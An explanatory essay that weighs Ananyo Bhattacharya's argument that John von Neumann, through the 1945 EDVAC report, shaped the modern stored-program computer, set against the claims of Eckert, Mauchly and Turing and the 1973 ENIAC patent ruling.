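# Ananyo Bhattacharya's account of John von Neumann's role in creating the modern computer

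## What does Bhattacharya claim about von Neumann and the computer?

Ananyo Bhattacharya, a science writer based in London, argues that today's computers descend from John von Neumann more directly than from anyone else. He makes the argument in *The Man from the Future* (2021), a biography of the Hungarian-American mathematician arranged mostly by subject, in a chapter titled "The Convoluted Birth of the Modern Computer". He restated it in *How the information age really began* (2022), an essay for the online magazine Engelsberg Ideas, and in several posts. Bhattacharya has a physics degree from Oxford and a doctorate in protein crystallography from Imperial College London, and he worked in medical research before turning to journalism.

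Von Neumann (1903–1957) grew up in a wealthy Jewish family in Budapest and became known young for his work in very abstract mathematics. His doctoral thesis, published in 1925, dealt with problems in set theory, the theory of collections on which mathematicians hoped to found their whole subject. In 1932 he gave quantum mechanics its first rigorous mathematical form. By then he had moved to Princeton University, and in 1933 he became one of the first professors at the Institute for Advanced Study, a new research centre in the same town. He expected another world war and made himself an expert on the mathematics of explosions. In 1943 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recruited him for the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos, where he helped to design the implosion device, the type of bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The project required many calculations, and von Neumann began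 looking around the country for machines that could help.

### ENIAC and the stored program

Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School were then building an electronic computer for the US Army. John Mauchly, a former physics teacher, and J. Presper Eckert, who ran the school's electronics teaching laboratory, had designed ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer) to calculate artillery firing tables, which list how far a shell flies under different conditions. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An early history of computing at Princeton*, a single table had 3,000 entries, and people did the multiplications by hand. ENIAC filled a room of about 30 by 56 feet, contained about 18,000 vacuum tubes and could do more than 300 multiplications a second.

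That speed made the machine hard to control. Earlier automatic calculators read their instructions one at a time from punched paper tape, but no tape reader could have kept ENIAC's circuits busy, as the historians Haigh and Priestley (2016) explain in *Where Code Comes From*. Eckert and Mauchly put the sequence of operations into the wiring instead. ENIAC consisted of dozens of units, most of them specialised for one job such as multiplying, storing a number or counting repetitions. When a unit finished its operation, it sent a pulse down a cable to start the next unit, whose switches determined what it did. With the right cabling, ENIAC could switch between courses of action and run loops inside loops, up to ten deep. But each new problem in effect required a new machine, and it could take days to draw a diagram of the connections, move the cables, reset the switches and test the result.

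A stored-program computer holds its instructions as numbers in the same internal memory as its data. One number might mean "add", and a second might give the memory location of the value to add. The control unit fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next. An operator can change the job by reading a new list of numbers into memory, without changing the hardware. Eckert promised an audience in 1946 that ENIAC's planned successor, EDVAC, would have "no cords, no plugs, and few switches".

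A less obvious benefit is that a program can do arithmetic on its own instructions. Suppose a machine has to add up a hundred numbers stored in locations 1 to 100. The programmer could write a hundred instructions, one for each location, or she could write "add the number in location 1" and a few more instructions that raise the address by one and repeat the addition. Speaking at Harvard in 1947, Mauchly counted this among the fundamental features of the new machines because the operator no longer had to write out every variation by hand. The length and complexity of a program now depended on the size of the memory rather than the supply of cables.

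Eckert and Mauchly saw the drawbacks of rewiring ENIAC, according to the Computer History Museum, but urgent war work left them no time to explore storing programs in memory instead. Memory was also very expensive. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014), report that ENIAC used about 11,000 of its tubes for a writable memory of 200 decimal digits. Eckert estimated that its cables, switches and tables of constants held the equivalent of another 7,000 digits, which was too much to move into vacuum tubes. The mercury delay line, which Eckert invented, made a large memory affordable by storing digits as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury. Any account that gives von Neumann the main credit for the stored program has to acknowledge Eckert's invention.

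### The meeting on the platform

Von Neumann came to ENIAC through Herman Goldstine, a mathematician who had joined the army and was working on firing tables at the Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Goldstine was also the army's link to the Moore School. Bhattacharya's Engelsberg Ideas essay opens with their meeting. Goldstine was waiting for a train one evening in the summer of 1944 when he recognised von Neumann, whose lectures he had attended, and introduced himself. They chatted pleasantly until Goldstine mentioned the electronic computer. After that, he remembered, the conversation was "more like the oral examination for the doctor's degree in mathematics".

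By August, von Neumann was visiting the Moore School. ENIAC was still more than a year from completion, and one of his first contributions was to keep the army funding the project by arguing that the machine would be useful for much more than firing tables. Bhattacharya says von Neumann was also already thinking about a quite different kind of computer.

The story of the meeting on the platform depends on Goldstine's memory. The IEEE Computer Society's biography *Herman Heine Goldstine* describes it as something Goldstine "claimed" and places it in Philadelphia, while other accounts place it in Aberdeen. Von Neumann would probably have heard about ENIAC soon anyway, because he sat on an advisory committee to the army's ballistics laboratory. In *The World John von Neumann Built*, The Nation's reviewer complained that chance meetings at stations seem to lead Bhattacharya's von Neumann from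 one discovery to the next, while the government agencies that coordinated American war research hardly appear. The complaint is fair here, although Bhattacharya's thesis doesn't depend on the meeting.

### The thesis

Bhattacharya writes that the origin of the information age can be traced "much more directly to von Neumann" than to the famous pioneers Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical general-purpose computer in the nineteenth century, Ada Lovelace, who published a planned computation for it in 1843, or the British mathematician Alan Turing. This comparison omits Eckert and Mauchly, von Neumann's most important rivals for the credit. Bhattacharya addresses them later, saying that nobody working on ENIAC, and "perhaps" nobody anywhere, understood as well as von Neumann did how to structure a flexible computer. The result was the 1945 "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", which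 Bhattacharya calls the most influential document in the history of computing. He says nearly every computer in use follows its plan.

In a thread of posts in January 2025, Bhattacharya based his case for von Neumann's role on an idea, a principle and a machine. His 2022 essay doesn't use these headings, but it makes arguments about a design, patents and a computer that other people copied.

Bhattacharya argues that von Neumann turned abstract results in logic, by Kurt Gödel and by Turing, into a practical blueprint for the computer. He thinks von Neumann's early work on set theory had prepared him for this, and Morneau-Guerin (2022), reviewing *The Man from the Future* for the Mathematical Association of America, reports the same claim from the book. On patents, Bhattacharya stresses that von Neumann wanted to keep as much of the field as he could "in the public domain". Von Neumann and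 Goldstine sent progress reports on their Princeton computer, the IAS machine, to about 175 institutions, and Bhattacharya concludes that von Neumann built the principles of the later open-source movement into computing from the start. Almost the same sentences appear in the book. Bhattacharya also describes IBM's first commercial computer as practically a carbon copy of the IAS machine.

The argument about design is a claim to originality, which Eckert and Mauchly disputed from the beginning. The other two arguments don't depend on that claim, because they concern how the design spread. A critic who credited Eckert and Mauchly with every idea in the First Draft would still have to explain why other builders worked from von Neumann's report and copied his machine.

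Some promoters and admirers of *The Man from the Future* claim more for von Neumann than Bhattacharya does. Penguin's online blurb credits von Neumann with creating "the first ever programmable digital computer". Robinson's (2021) Physics World review, *Brilliant polymath, troubled person*, says that after the war von Neumann helped design the first programmable electronic computer. But ENIAC, finished in 1945, was already programmable and electronic, and Bhattacharya calls it the brainchild of Mauchly and Eckert.

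### The rivals, and what counts as a computer

Bhattacharya uses "modern computer" to mean a computer that holds its program in internal memory. No machine built before 1945 did this. Babbage's Analytical Engine would have read its instructions from chains of punched cards, with a second set of cards specifying which numbers to use, but nobody ever built it. Bhattacharya says that Lovelace wrote a program for it that never ran. Haigh and Priestley don't consider her table a program. They regard it as a trace of the machine's operation because it left out the information needed to steer the engine through its loops.

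Konrad Zuse's Z3, which ran in Berlin in 1941, and the Mark I that IBM built for Harvard both read coded arithmetic instructions from punched tape. To repeat a sequence on the Mark I, the staff glued the ends of the tape together into a loop. When the loop finished, the machine stopped and an operator put on the next tape. The Atanasoff–Berry computer, which John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry built at Iowa State College, was electronic but could only solve systems of linear equations, so it had no program to store. Operators set up Colossus, the British wartime codebreaking machine, with switches and plugs. ENIAC, as first built, did not store its program in memory either.

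Bhattacharya also passes over Babbage and Lovelace because Lovelace's work was rediscovered only long after the first EDVAC-type computers were running. This is the stronger of his two reasons because it does not depend on a definition. Haigh and Priestley agree that the designers of the 1940s knew nothing of Babbage's plans.

Other definitions do pick other winners:

| What the machine has to be | First to qualify |
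|---|---|
| A design for a general-purpose automatic computer, built or not | Babbage's Analytical Engine |
| A working calculator that follows a punched program | Zuse's Z3 (1941) |
| Electronic and digital, even if for one task only | Atanasoff–Berry computer (1942) |
| Electronic, digital and general-purpose | ENIAC (1945) |
| Electronic, with its program in writable memory | Manchester Baby (June 1948) |
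| The same, in regular practical service | EDSAC, at Cambridge (1949) |

These attributions are also disputed. The computer scientist Brian Randell denied that ENIAC was general-purpose, because it could not use earlier results to select among items in its writable memory. In 1973 a US judge ruled that Atanasoff, not Eckert and Mauchly, had been the first to invent the automatic electronic digital computer, as Scientific American's *Who built the first computer?* recounts. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* credits both Turing and von Neumann, because its test is whether the designers meant from the start to build a machine that could carry out any computation, given enough memory. Babbage, Zuse and Colossus fail this test too. Haigh and colleagues say that historians no longer regard "which was the first computer?" as a legitimate question, because the answer depends almost entirely on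 the definition.

Bhattacharya's claim must be that other computers descended from von Neumann's work, not that he built the first of anything, since his own machine, which began work in 1951, is not in the table. The last two rows support this claim, because the builders of both machines drew on the EDVAC design.

The phrase "stored program", on which his definition rests, does not occur in the First Draft, and neither does the word "program". The earliest use that Haigh and colleagues could find dates from 1949, when a team at IBM needed to distinguish instructions held in memory from those wired on a plugboard. Historians adopted the phrase in the 1970s, beginning with Goldstine's *The Computer from Pascal to von Neumann* (1972), which he wrote, according to the IEEE Computer Society, primarily to highlight von Neumann's contributions. The definition that favours von Neumann therefore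 owes something to Goldstine, his closest collaborator. That is a reason for some caution, though not a very strong one, because engineers in the 1940s were already speaking of "EDVAC-type" machines. Haigh and Priestley would define the modern computer differently, because they consider a single code for both arithmetic and control the more important novelty, but that too began with the First Draft.

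### Sources and reception

For the technical history, Bhattacharya relies on *ENIAC in Action*, by Haigh, Priestley and Crispin Rope, which he quotes in the essay. Haigh said in Scientific American's podcast *The Weather Myth* that Bhattacharya "sent us the draft chapter on computing" and that he and his colleagues helped to steer it. This speaks well of Bhattacharya's care, but it also means that the historians' agreement with the book is not independent confirmation. Their own conclusions still carry weight, since they published them years before the book came out. In 2014 they advised historians to treat the "stored program concept" with much the same suspicion as "first computer", while Bhattacharya bases his case on it.

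Reviewers mostly liked the book. The Complete Review's *The Man from the Future* (2022) gives it a B+ and summarizes other reviews as finding it excellent on the science but short on the man. Stephen Budiansky, in the Wall Street Journal, thought it was a biography of von Neumann's ideas rather than of von Neumann himself. Morneau-Guerin called it "the ultimate reference", but this praises its clear explanations across many fields and does little to settle who deserves credit for the computer. Paul Duguid came closer to that question in the Times Literary Supplement, reminding readers that von Neumann did not work alone on either the computer or the bomb. The Nation's reviewer made a similar point about the Institute for Advanced Study, which helped to pay for the Princeton machine, insisted on sending out the progress reports and shared von Neumann's opposition to patents. On that view,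 his employer deserves part of the credit for keeping the design public.

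## What was in the 1945 EDVAC report, and how much of it was von Neumann's own?

*First draft of a report on the EDVAC* (von Neumann, 1945) described a computer that nobody had yet built. Von Neumann never finished the report. Its 101 mimeographed pages covered some parts of the machine in great detail and others hardly at all.

Von Neumann divided the computer into five parts, which he called organs. The central arithmetic part adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides. The central control fetches instructions and makes the other parts carry them out in the right order. A single memory holds both instructions and numbers, and the input and output organs carry information into and out of the machine. Engineers now call this arrangement the von Neumann architecture. Haigh and colleagues also include the rule that the machine does only one thing at a time, and the small internal stores that hold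 the current instruction and the location of the next one.

Von Neumann drew the circuits as networks of idealised neurons, which he took from a 1943 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts. Each neuron either fires or does not. It fires a fixed time after enough of its inputs have fired, unless another input blocks it. A neuron that needs two inputs at once works as a logical "and", and one that needs only one of the two works as an "or". Von Neumann could draw an adder as a network of these neurons without mentioning vacuum tubes. In his Engelsberg Ideas essay, Bhattacharya says von Neumann chose this approach because he didn't want to get bogged down in engineering and because ENIAC was still confidential. The First Draft cites only the McCulloch and Pitts paper.

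The EDVAC was to represent all quantities in binary, which suits parts that are either on or off. Each word of memory had 32 binary digits, and an instruction used 13 digits to specify a memory location. Thirteen digits can distinguish 8,192 locations, so the memory would have held 262,144 digits, or 32 kilobytes. That would have been several hundred times ENIAC's writable memory. Von Neumann planned to build the memory from Eckert's mercury delay lines.

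Von Neumann was oddly hesitant about keeping programs and data in the same memory, the feature that later made the report famous. He wrote that different parts of the memory would do different jobs, but that it was "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". The problems he cared about needed an enormous memory for data, their programs would be small by comparison, and using the same equipment for both would make the machine simpler.

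### A loop that changes its own instructions

One digit in each word showed whether the word was a number or an instruction. A program that wrote over a number replaced the whole word, but one that wrote over an instruction replaced only the address, the part that specifies a memory location. A program could therefore change where an instruction's data came from, but it could not turn an addition into a multiplication.

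Programs needed this ability constantly, because the First Draft had no special instruction for repeating a step or for choosing between two courses of action. Suppose the machine has to add up the numbers 7, 4, 9 and 5, which are in locations 1 to 4. Location 20 holds the running total, which starts at 0. Location 21 holds the address of the current number, which starts at 1. A simplified program, in which each line stands for several of von Neumann's instructions, might look like this:

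- **100:** Add the number in location 1 to the running total.
- **101:** Add 1 to the number in location 21.
- **102:** Copy the number in location 21 into instruction 100, as its new address.
- **103:** If location 21 now holds 5, pick the number 105. Otherwise pick 100. Copy the chosen number into instruction 104, as its new address.
- **104:** Go to location 100.
- **105:** Stop.

| Pass | Instruction 100 adds | Running total | New address in 100 | Instruction 104 goes to |
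|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, from location 1 | 7 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 4, from location 2 | 11 | 3 | 100 |
| 3 | 9, from location 3 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
| 4 | 5, from location 4 | 25 | 5 | 105 |

Line 103 works because the arithmetic organ could choose between two numbers according to the sign of a third. To add up a thousand numbers, the programmer would have to raise the limit in line 103 and move the program out of the way of the list, but would not need to add any lines.

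Haigh and colleagues think von Neumann took simplicity too far here. The builders of the first machines of this type gave them a special instruction for conditional jumps. The Manchester Mark 1 also had an index register, a small store whose contents the machine adds to an address, so that a program can step through a list without altering any instruction. Von Neumann's own group at Princeton dropped the protection against overwriting whole instructions. Programmers later considered self-altering programs bad practice, although an operating system still has to write other programs into memory.

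The machine in the First Draft treated instruction words and number words differently, so its programs were not simply data. Textbook accounts often credit the original design with freedoms that came later. The University of Vermont's *Stored program paradigm* (2025), for example, states that programs could be modified or even generated by other programs because they were simply data in memory.

### The bottleneck

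In the loop above, the control organ has to fetch twenty instructions to add four numbers, as well as the numbers themselves. It fetches them all from the same memory, one at a time, and this limit is called the von Neumann bottleneck. With delay lines the wait could be long, because the machine could read a word only when its pulses reached the end of the tube. Bhattacharya compares the bottleneck to people standing in a line who can pass messages only forwards or backwards, and says fetching takes much longer than the processing that follows.

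He thinks the simplicity of the design makes up for this drawback. ENIAC had twenty units that could add and subtract, while EDVAC would have one, so there would be less circuitry to go wrong. Von Neumann made the same argument in 1945, when he wrote that the machine should contain as few elements as possible and never perform two operations at once. He admitted that everyone else designing fast computers had been moving in the opposite direction.

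The machines that followed were smaller than ENIAC, which had 18,000 tubes. Cambridge's EDSAC and von Neumann's Princeton computer had about 3,000 each, and Britain's Pilot ACE had 800. As Haigh and colleagues point out, most of the reduction came from new kinds of memory, such as Eckert's delay line and the storage tubes used in other machines. ENIAC's memory alone had 11,000 tubes. The simpler logic also helped, as Bhattacharya says, since the rest of ENIAC had about 7,000 tubes, more than twice as many as the whole of EDSAC.

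### Eckert and Mauchly's case

Goldstine was delighted with the report. He told von Neumann that it gave the first "complete logical framework for the machine", and he complained that ENIAC was "chuck full of gadgets" included only because Mauchly liked them. He had the text typed, with only von Neumann's name on the title page, and sent dozens of copies to people interested in building computers.

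Eckert and Mauchly were furious. They were hoping to patent parts of the design, and they accused von Neumann of rehashing their work and exaggerating his own contribution. Goldstine almost certainly knew about their patent plans. In May 1945, the month before he circulated the report, he sent von Neumann comments on it that included a sketch of an adding circuit and a note that Eckert and Mauchly were patenting it.

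Their best evidence is a description Eckert wrote in January 1944, seven months before von Neumann first came to the Moore School. In it, Eckert proposed a computer that would keep its operating instructions in "exactly the same sort of memory device as that used for numbers". *John von Neumann, John Mauchly, and the Invention of the Modern Computer* (Garfield, 1991) reprints an article by the science writer T. A. Heppenheimer that quotes the description. By that summer, Eckert and Mauchly were thinking seriously about a successor to ENIAC, and Eckert was working on the delay line. Mauchly later recalled that von Neumann raced ahead with ideas for better computers "because that's what we were talking to him about".

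This is strong evidence that von Neumann did not bring the idea of internal program storage to Philadelphia, but weaker evidence that Eckert had already designed the machine described in the First Draft. Instructions and data can be stored in the same sort of device without sharing a memory, and the quoted sentence doesn't explain how instructions would be coded or how a program would change an address.

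Eckert gave his own argument for a single memory in a 1946 lecture. Some problems need a long program and little data, and others need the reverse. If program and data share one memory, the designer can leave the balance to the user instead of guessing it. The lecture came a year after the First Draft, so it can't prove that Eckert had the idea first. But it does show that an engineer could arrive at the design by thinking about cost and convenience, without mathematical logic.

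Some evidence from the time also favours von Neumann. Goldstine told his superior that von Neumann was putting enormous energy into "working out the logical controls of the machine". Goldstine admired von Neumann, but he wrote this before any dispute about credit arose. Heppenheimer adds that the discussions became more systematic after von Neumann joined, with regular meetings and written minutes.

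### Bhattacharya's reply

In his 2025 posts, Bhattacharya answers the charge of theft with three points. Goldstine, not von Neumann, added the cover sheet. Haigh, Priestley and Rope concluded that von Neumann took ideas from the group's meetings and combined them into one design. Arthur Burks, an engineer who had worked on ENIAC, agreed that von Neumann's contribution was crucial.

The cover sheet explains how the report came to have one name on it, but not why von Neumann, according to Heppenheimer, refused to share credit for the ideas with Eckert, Mauchly or anyone else in a later patent dispute. Burks is a useful witness because he knew the ENIAC team from the inside, but he was not neutral, since he went on to work for von Neumann at Princeton. *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, which carried the names of Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann,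 described a machine with much the same main organs as EDVAC.

The historians are more guarded than Bhattacharya's summary suggests. In their 2014 article, Haigh and colleagues describe the division of credit as "widely and heatedly debated" and say that Eckert and Mauchly created at least some of the ideas in the First Draft. They also accept that one might question naming the architecture after von Neumann alone, and offer "EDVAC architecture paradigm" as an alternative. But they agree with Bhattacharya's main point that the way the report combined its features had a remarkable influence, even though not every feature was new.

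They also divide the "stored-program concept" into three sets of ideas, which makes credit easier to assign. The first is the von Neumann architecture. The second is what they call the EDVAC hardware paradigm: large delay-line or storage-tube memories, fully electronic logic, binary numbers and as little duplicate equipment as possible. The third is the modern code paradigm, their name for the First Draft's programming style. A program is a single series of coded instructions in numbered locations, each specifying one of a small set of operations. The machine carries them out in order, without human help, unless an instruction makes it jump elsewhere, and the addresses in the instructions can change as the program runs. The loop above has all of these features.

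Eckert has the best claim to the hardware, since none of it would have been affordable without a large, cheap memory. Von Neumann has the best claim to the code and the pared-down logical structure, which Goldstine saw him working on. Credit for the decision to put instructions and numbers in one memory is harder to divide between them, and nobody is likely to settle it now. Eckert had come close to the idea in January 1944, and the group discussed the new machine for months before von Neumann wrote anything down.

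Copeland and Sommaruga (2015) argue in *The Stored-Program Universal Computer* that the stored-program concept developed in layers over ten years and that most accounts exaggerate von Neumann's part in it. They object mainly that these accounts neglect Turing, but they also name Eckert, Mauchly and several later engineers among the contributors.

The Complete Review quotes Paul Duguid's objection that von Neumann did not work alone. This is a fair criticism of Bhattacharya's 2022 essay, which presents the First Draft as the result of von Neumann's "musings" and mentions neither the delay line nor what Eckert had written in 1944. It applies less to the 2025 posts, where Bhattacharya bases his defence on the group's meetings. Von Neumann gave Duguid's objection some support when he testified in 1947 that he had written the report to help clarify and coordinate "the thinking of the group".

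### The patents

Von Neumann also testified, according to the Engelsberg Ideas essay, that he had wanted to advance the building of fast computers by spreading the work quickly and widely. He considered this entirely proper and good for the country, and he feared that Eckert and Mauchly's commercial plans would slow progress. He wanted to keep the field in the public domain, and in mid-1947 most of the patent rights to his Princeton machine went to the government.

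Eckert and Mauchly applied for a patent on ENIAC on 26 June 1947. The date mattered because US law denied a patent if the invention had been in public use or in a printed publication more than a year before the application. Sperry Rand, which eventually acquired the rights, demanded royalties from other computer makers. Honeywell refused to pay, and in May 1967 the two companies sued each other.

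The trial took more than 135 days in 1971 and 1972, with 77 witnesses in court and over 32,000 exhibits. In *The Man from the Future*, Bhattacharya calls it the longest trial in the history of the federal courts, although Iowa State University, which holds some of Honeywell's files, says only that it was one of the longest. On 19 October 1973, Judge Earl Larson of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled in *Honeywell Inc. v. Sperry Rand Corp. and Illinois Scientific Developments, Inc* that the patent was invalid on several grounds.

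The simplest was public use before the cut-off date of 26 June 1946. ENIAC began calculations for Los Alamos on 10 December 1945, and the Moore School showed it to the press the following February. The judge ruled that this use barred everything the patent covered.

He also found that Eckert and Mauchly had derived the invention from John Atanasoff. Bhattacharya wrote in 2025 that Eckert had visited Atanasoff, but the visitor was Mauchly, in 1941. The Independent's account of the ruling and a reader's letter in Invention & Technology's *What of Atanasoff?* (1991) both name Mauchly. The mistake may come from the judgment. In the sentence quoted in the IEEE Computer Society's *Earl R. Larson*, the judge says that "Eckert and Mauchly" took the subject matter from Atanasoff, without saying which of them had met him. The error doesn't affect the case for von Neumann, because Atanasoff's machine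 had no stored program.

The First Draft was another ground for invalidating the ENIAC patent, which the judge called "prior publication by von Neumann". Sperry Rand had described its patent as covering "the invention of the Automatic Electronic Digital Computer", so an earlier description of any such machine, including EDVAC, could defeat it. The report's small circulation didn't matter, because according to the LexisNexis headnotes to the judgment, sending a few copies to experts outside the author's organisation is enough to count as publication.

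Larson (1973) barred the owners of the ENIAC patent from enforcing it against Honeywell and its customers, but rejected Honeywell's claims under competition law. He did not decide who had invented the stored program, which ENIAC lacked when Eckert and Mauchly built it.

### Did von Neumann build open source into computing?

Bhattacharya ends his account of the trial with his claim about the open-source movement, whose members share the text of their programs so that others can use and improve them.

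The comparison has some merit. Von Neumann stated his aim at the time, gave up most of the rights to his own machine, and worked on a design that anyone could copy. By the court's reasoning, a year after the First Draft was distributed, nobody in the United States could apply for a patent on what it described.

But the ENIAC patent would have failed even without von Neumann, because public use was enough to invalidate it. The early computer industry was not very open. Honeywell complained in court that Sperry Rand and IBM had agreed in 1956 to share all their computer patents and technical knowledge with each other, excluding competitors. Von Neumann himself had advised IBM. His work at Princeton looks more like ordinary academic publishing than open source, which depends on licences that guarantee users the right to change and pass on a program.

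Bhattacharya's two arguments are also in tension. He points out that Goldstine put the cover sheet on the First Draft, which clears von Neumann of claiming sole credit for it. But Goldstine also had the report typed and sent it out, so he deserves much of the credit for making the design public. The 1946 summer school at the Moore School, where Eckert and Mauchly lectured, also did much to spread the design.

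## Did Turing's work shape von Neumann's design?

Bhattacharya has given two different answers. In his 2022 Engelsberg Ideas essay, he wrote that von Neumann had turned the abstract ideas of Gödel and Turing into the computer's "canonical blueprint". In his January 2025 thread, he wrote that Turing had "nothing at all to do with the modern computer", and he called the machine Turing designed after the war a dead end.

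Von Neumann's credit depends partly on the answer. If the stored program grew out of mathematical logic, von Neumann brought expertise in it to Philadelphia that Eckert and Mauchly lacked. But Turing would then also deserve some of the credit.

### Gödel's numbers

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert wanted to show that mathematics was complete (every true statement has a proof), consistent (no proof leads to a contradiction) and decidable (a step-by-step procedure can tell whether any given statement is provable). Von Neumann worked on this programme as a young man. Gödel showed in 1931 that completeness could not be achieved. For his proof, he gave every formula a number so that he could express claims about formulas within arithmetic itself.

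In a simplified version of Gödel's method, the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2. A formula's number is the product of the prime numbers in order, each raised to the power of the matching symbol's code. The formula "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, which is 90. Every whole number greater than 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone given 90 can recover the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, and the list can have a number too. The statement "this list proves that formula" then becomes an arithmetical relation between two numbers.

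Bhattacharya sees Gödel's use of numbers to represent formulas as the central idea of software, because a computer also holds its instructions as numbers. He quotes the mathematician Martin Davis, who thought a sequence of 45 numbered formulas in Gödel's paper looked very much like a computer program. Gödel's work did resemble programming in that he built complicated definitions out of simpler ones. But he didn't describe a machine to carry out the computations or a memory to hold the numbers, which would have been impractically large. Even if every symbol had the code 1, a formula of twenty symbols would have a number 27 digits long.

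Bhattacharya also quotes von Neumann's 1945 remark that words coding orders "are handled in the memory just like numbers". Von Neumann was describing the computer he planned to build at Princeton. The First Draft treated instructions and numbers differently, so the parallel with Gödel fits the Princeton machine better than it fits EDVAC.

### Turing's tape

Turing answered Hilbert's question about decidability in his 1936 paper "On Computable Numbers". To prove that no decision procedure existed, he first had to define exactly what a procedure was. He imagined a machine with a finite number of states and an endless tape divided into squares. The machine reads one square at a time. A table of rules determines, for each combination of state and symbol, what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Paulson (2022), in *On Turing machines*, stresses that Turing was modelling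 a person writing on paper at a desk, not designing a computer.

Turing also turned instructions into numbers, so a whole table of rules became one long number. He coded the rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2" as 313325311. Each 3 begins a state or symbol, the number of 1s after it identifies the state, the number of 2s identifies the symbol, and 5 means "move right".

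The universal machine starts with another machine's coded table on its tape, where it also keeps a record of that machine's state, position and written symbols. To imitate one step, it reads the current state and symbol from the record, finds the matching rule in the coded table, and writes out the new state, position and symbols. It then repeats the process for the next step. The universal machine's own rules stay the same whichever machine it imitates.

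Turing's universal machine is much closer to a stored-program computer than Gödel's numbering is, because one fixed mechanism can do any job, and its coded instructions share a tape with its data. But it lacks nearly everything an engineering plan needs. Haigh (2014), in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer*, points out that Turing's paper has no numbered memory locations and no operation codes followed by addresses. Turing also didn't describe a machine that alters its own instructions, which EDVAC had to do in every loop. Haigh compares the paper to Schrödinger's thought experiment about a cat, which did not contribute to the technology of killing cats. Bhattacharya quoted the comparison in 2025. Haigh also says that Turing's machine had no internal writable memory, but this is less convincing, since the tape is writable and Copeland and Sommaruga reasonably count it as the memory.

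Turing saw the main practical difficulty with tape himself. In a fragment of a 1945 draft, which Copeland and Sommaruga quote, he explained that the time needed to reach a digit on a tape grows in proportion to the number of digits stored. If the locations are numbered, about log₂ *N* binary digits are enough to specify one of *N* locations. For a memory the size of the one in the First Draft, with 262,144 digits, that is 18 digits, whereas a machine with a tape might have to move past a quarter of a million squares.

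### What von Neumann knew of Turing's paper

Turing and von Neumann met in Cambridge in 1935, and Turing was at Princeton from 1936 to 1938. Goldstine said that Turing's office was close to von Neumann's and that he was sure von Neumann had understood the significance of Turing's work "when the time came". But Goldstine only got to know von Neumann in 1944, so he was guessing about the Princeton years.

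Corry (2017), in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, finds little sign that Turing and von Neumann discussed logic at Princeton. Soon after he arrived, Turing wrote home that Princeton had many distinguished mathematicians, including von Neumann, but fewer "logic people" than the year before. Von Neumann had given up logic after Gödel's results. Few people attended Turing's talk on his 1936 paper that December, and only two people asked him for copies of the paper. Von Neumann thought highly of Turing, recommending him for a fellowship in 1937 and offering him a job as his assistant in 1938. But in the recommendation he praised Turing's work in two other branches of mathematics and didn't mention the 1936 paper.

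The most direct testimony that Turing influenced von Neumann comes from Stanley Frankel, who worked with von Neumann on the calculations at Los Alamos. Frankel wrote in 1972 that von Neumann knew the importance of Turing's paper in about 1943 or 1944, and that he "firmly emphasized" that the fundamental conception was Turing's. Julian Bigelow, the chief engineer of the Princeton computer, remembered von Neumann giving him the paper to read and called Turing's machine "the germinal idea".

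Corry distrusts recollections of this kind, which he considers vague and unsupported. They also conflict with one another. Max Newman, who had taught Turing at Cambridge and later ran the Manchester computing laboratory, is often cited by those who think Turing wanted to build his machine from the start. Yet Randell (2023) quotes Newman's statement that the designers of the new computers "did not yet know of Turing's work". Newman was almost certainly wrong about von Neumann, which shows that a single recollection is weak evidence.

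Von Neumann's own words are better evidence. In a letter of November 1946 to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, he credited Turing with a "great positive contribution", the proof that a single fixed machine can do the work of all the others. He praised the same result in lectures in 1948 and 1949. Copeland and Sommaruga read the letter and the 1949 lecture as clearly acknowledging that the basic ideas of the computer were Turing's. But the letter was about nervous systems and self-reproducing machines, and the lectures were about a general theory of automata, natural and artificial. Von Neumann did not say in any of them that he had used Turing's paper to design EDVAC.

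Von Neumann came closest to acknowledging Turing's influence in the 1946 report on the Princeton machine, which he wrote with Burks and Goldstine. They say that "formal-logical methods" make it easy to see that adequate codes for controlling a computer exist, and Burks later explained that they had Gödel and Turing in mind. In the next sentence of the report, however, they say that the decisive considerations in choosing a code are practical ones, such as simple equipment and speed. Burks also maintained that Turing had no influence on the machine's design. His two statements are compatible, because the designers could know from logic that a suitable code existed and still choose one on practical grounds.

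### The lectures in Goldstine's papers

Until recently nobody had a document from the EDVAC period in which von Neumann discussed Turing's machines. Then Mark Priestley, Haigh's co-author, found an undated typescript of three lectures by von Neumann, headed "High Speed Computing", among Goldstine's papers in Philadelphia. Von Neumann begins the third lecture by claiming that developing a computing machine "can be considered as a problem in logic". He then explains the universal machine, which he calls "simple and neat", before turning to the idealised neurons of McCulloch and Pitts.

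Both sides accept that the typescript proves von Neumann understood Turing's paper, but they disagree about when the typescript was written. Haigh and Priestley date it to the summer or autumn of 1945, after von Neumann had written the First Draft. They note that the typescript's circuit for adding binary numbers resembles one that Goldstine sketched for von Neumann in May. They also cite the notebook of Calvin Mooers, a navy engineer, who heard von Neumann review the work of Turing and Pitts that October.

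Copeland, in later work with a colleague, argues that the lecture took place in late 1944 or early 1945, when von Neumann was still working out the design. The same adding circuit appears in von Neumann's pencilled notes, an earlier page of which is dated 2 December 1944. Burks's minutes of a meeting on 23 March 1945 record von Neumann presenting adders that match those in the notes. This evidence rules out the idea that he needed Goldstine's sketch, but it doesn't quite establish the date of the lecture, because he could have reused an old circuit months later.

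An early date would support Copeland's view but wouldn't prove it. He thinks the universal machine gave von Neumann his solution to the problem of control, which was how to make an electronic machine carry out the right operations in the right order. In the First Draft, von Neumann separated the instructions for a particular problem from a general control organ that carries out any instructions it receives. The universal machine has the same division, but so did the Harvard Mark I, which von Neumann knew before he started on EDVAC. The Mark I's fixed machinery carried out the instructions on whatever tape the operators fed into it. The typescript of the First Draft also breaks off before von Neumann explains how the control would work.

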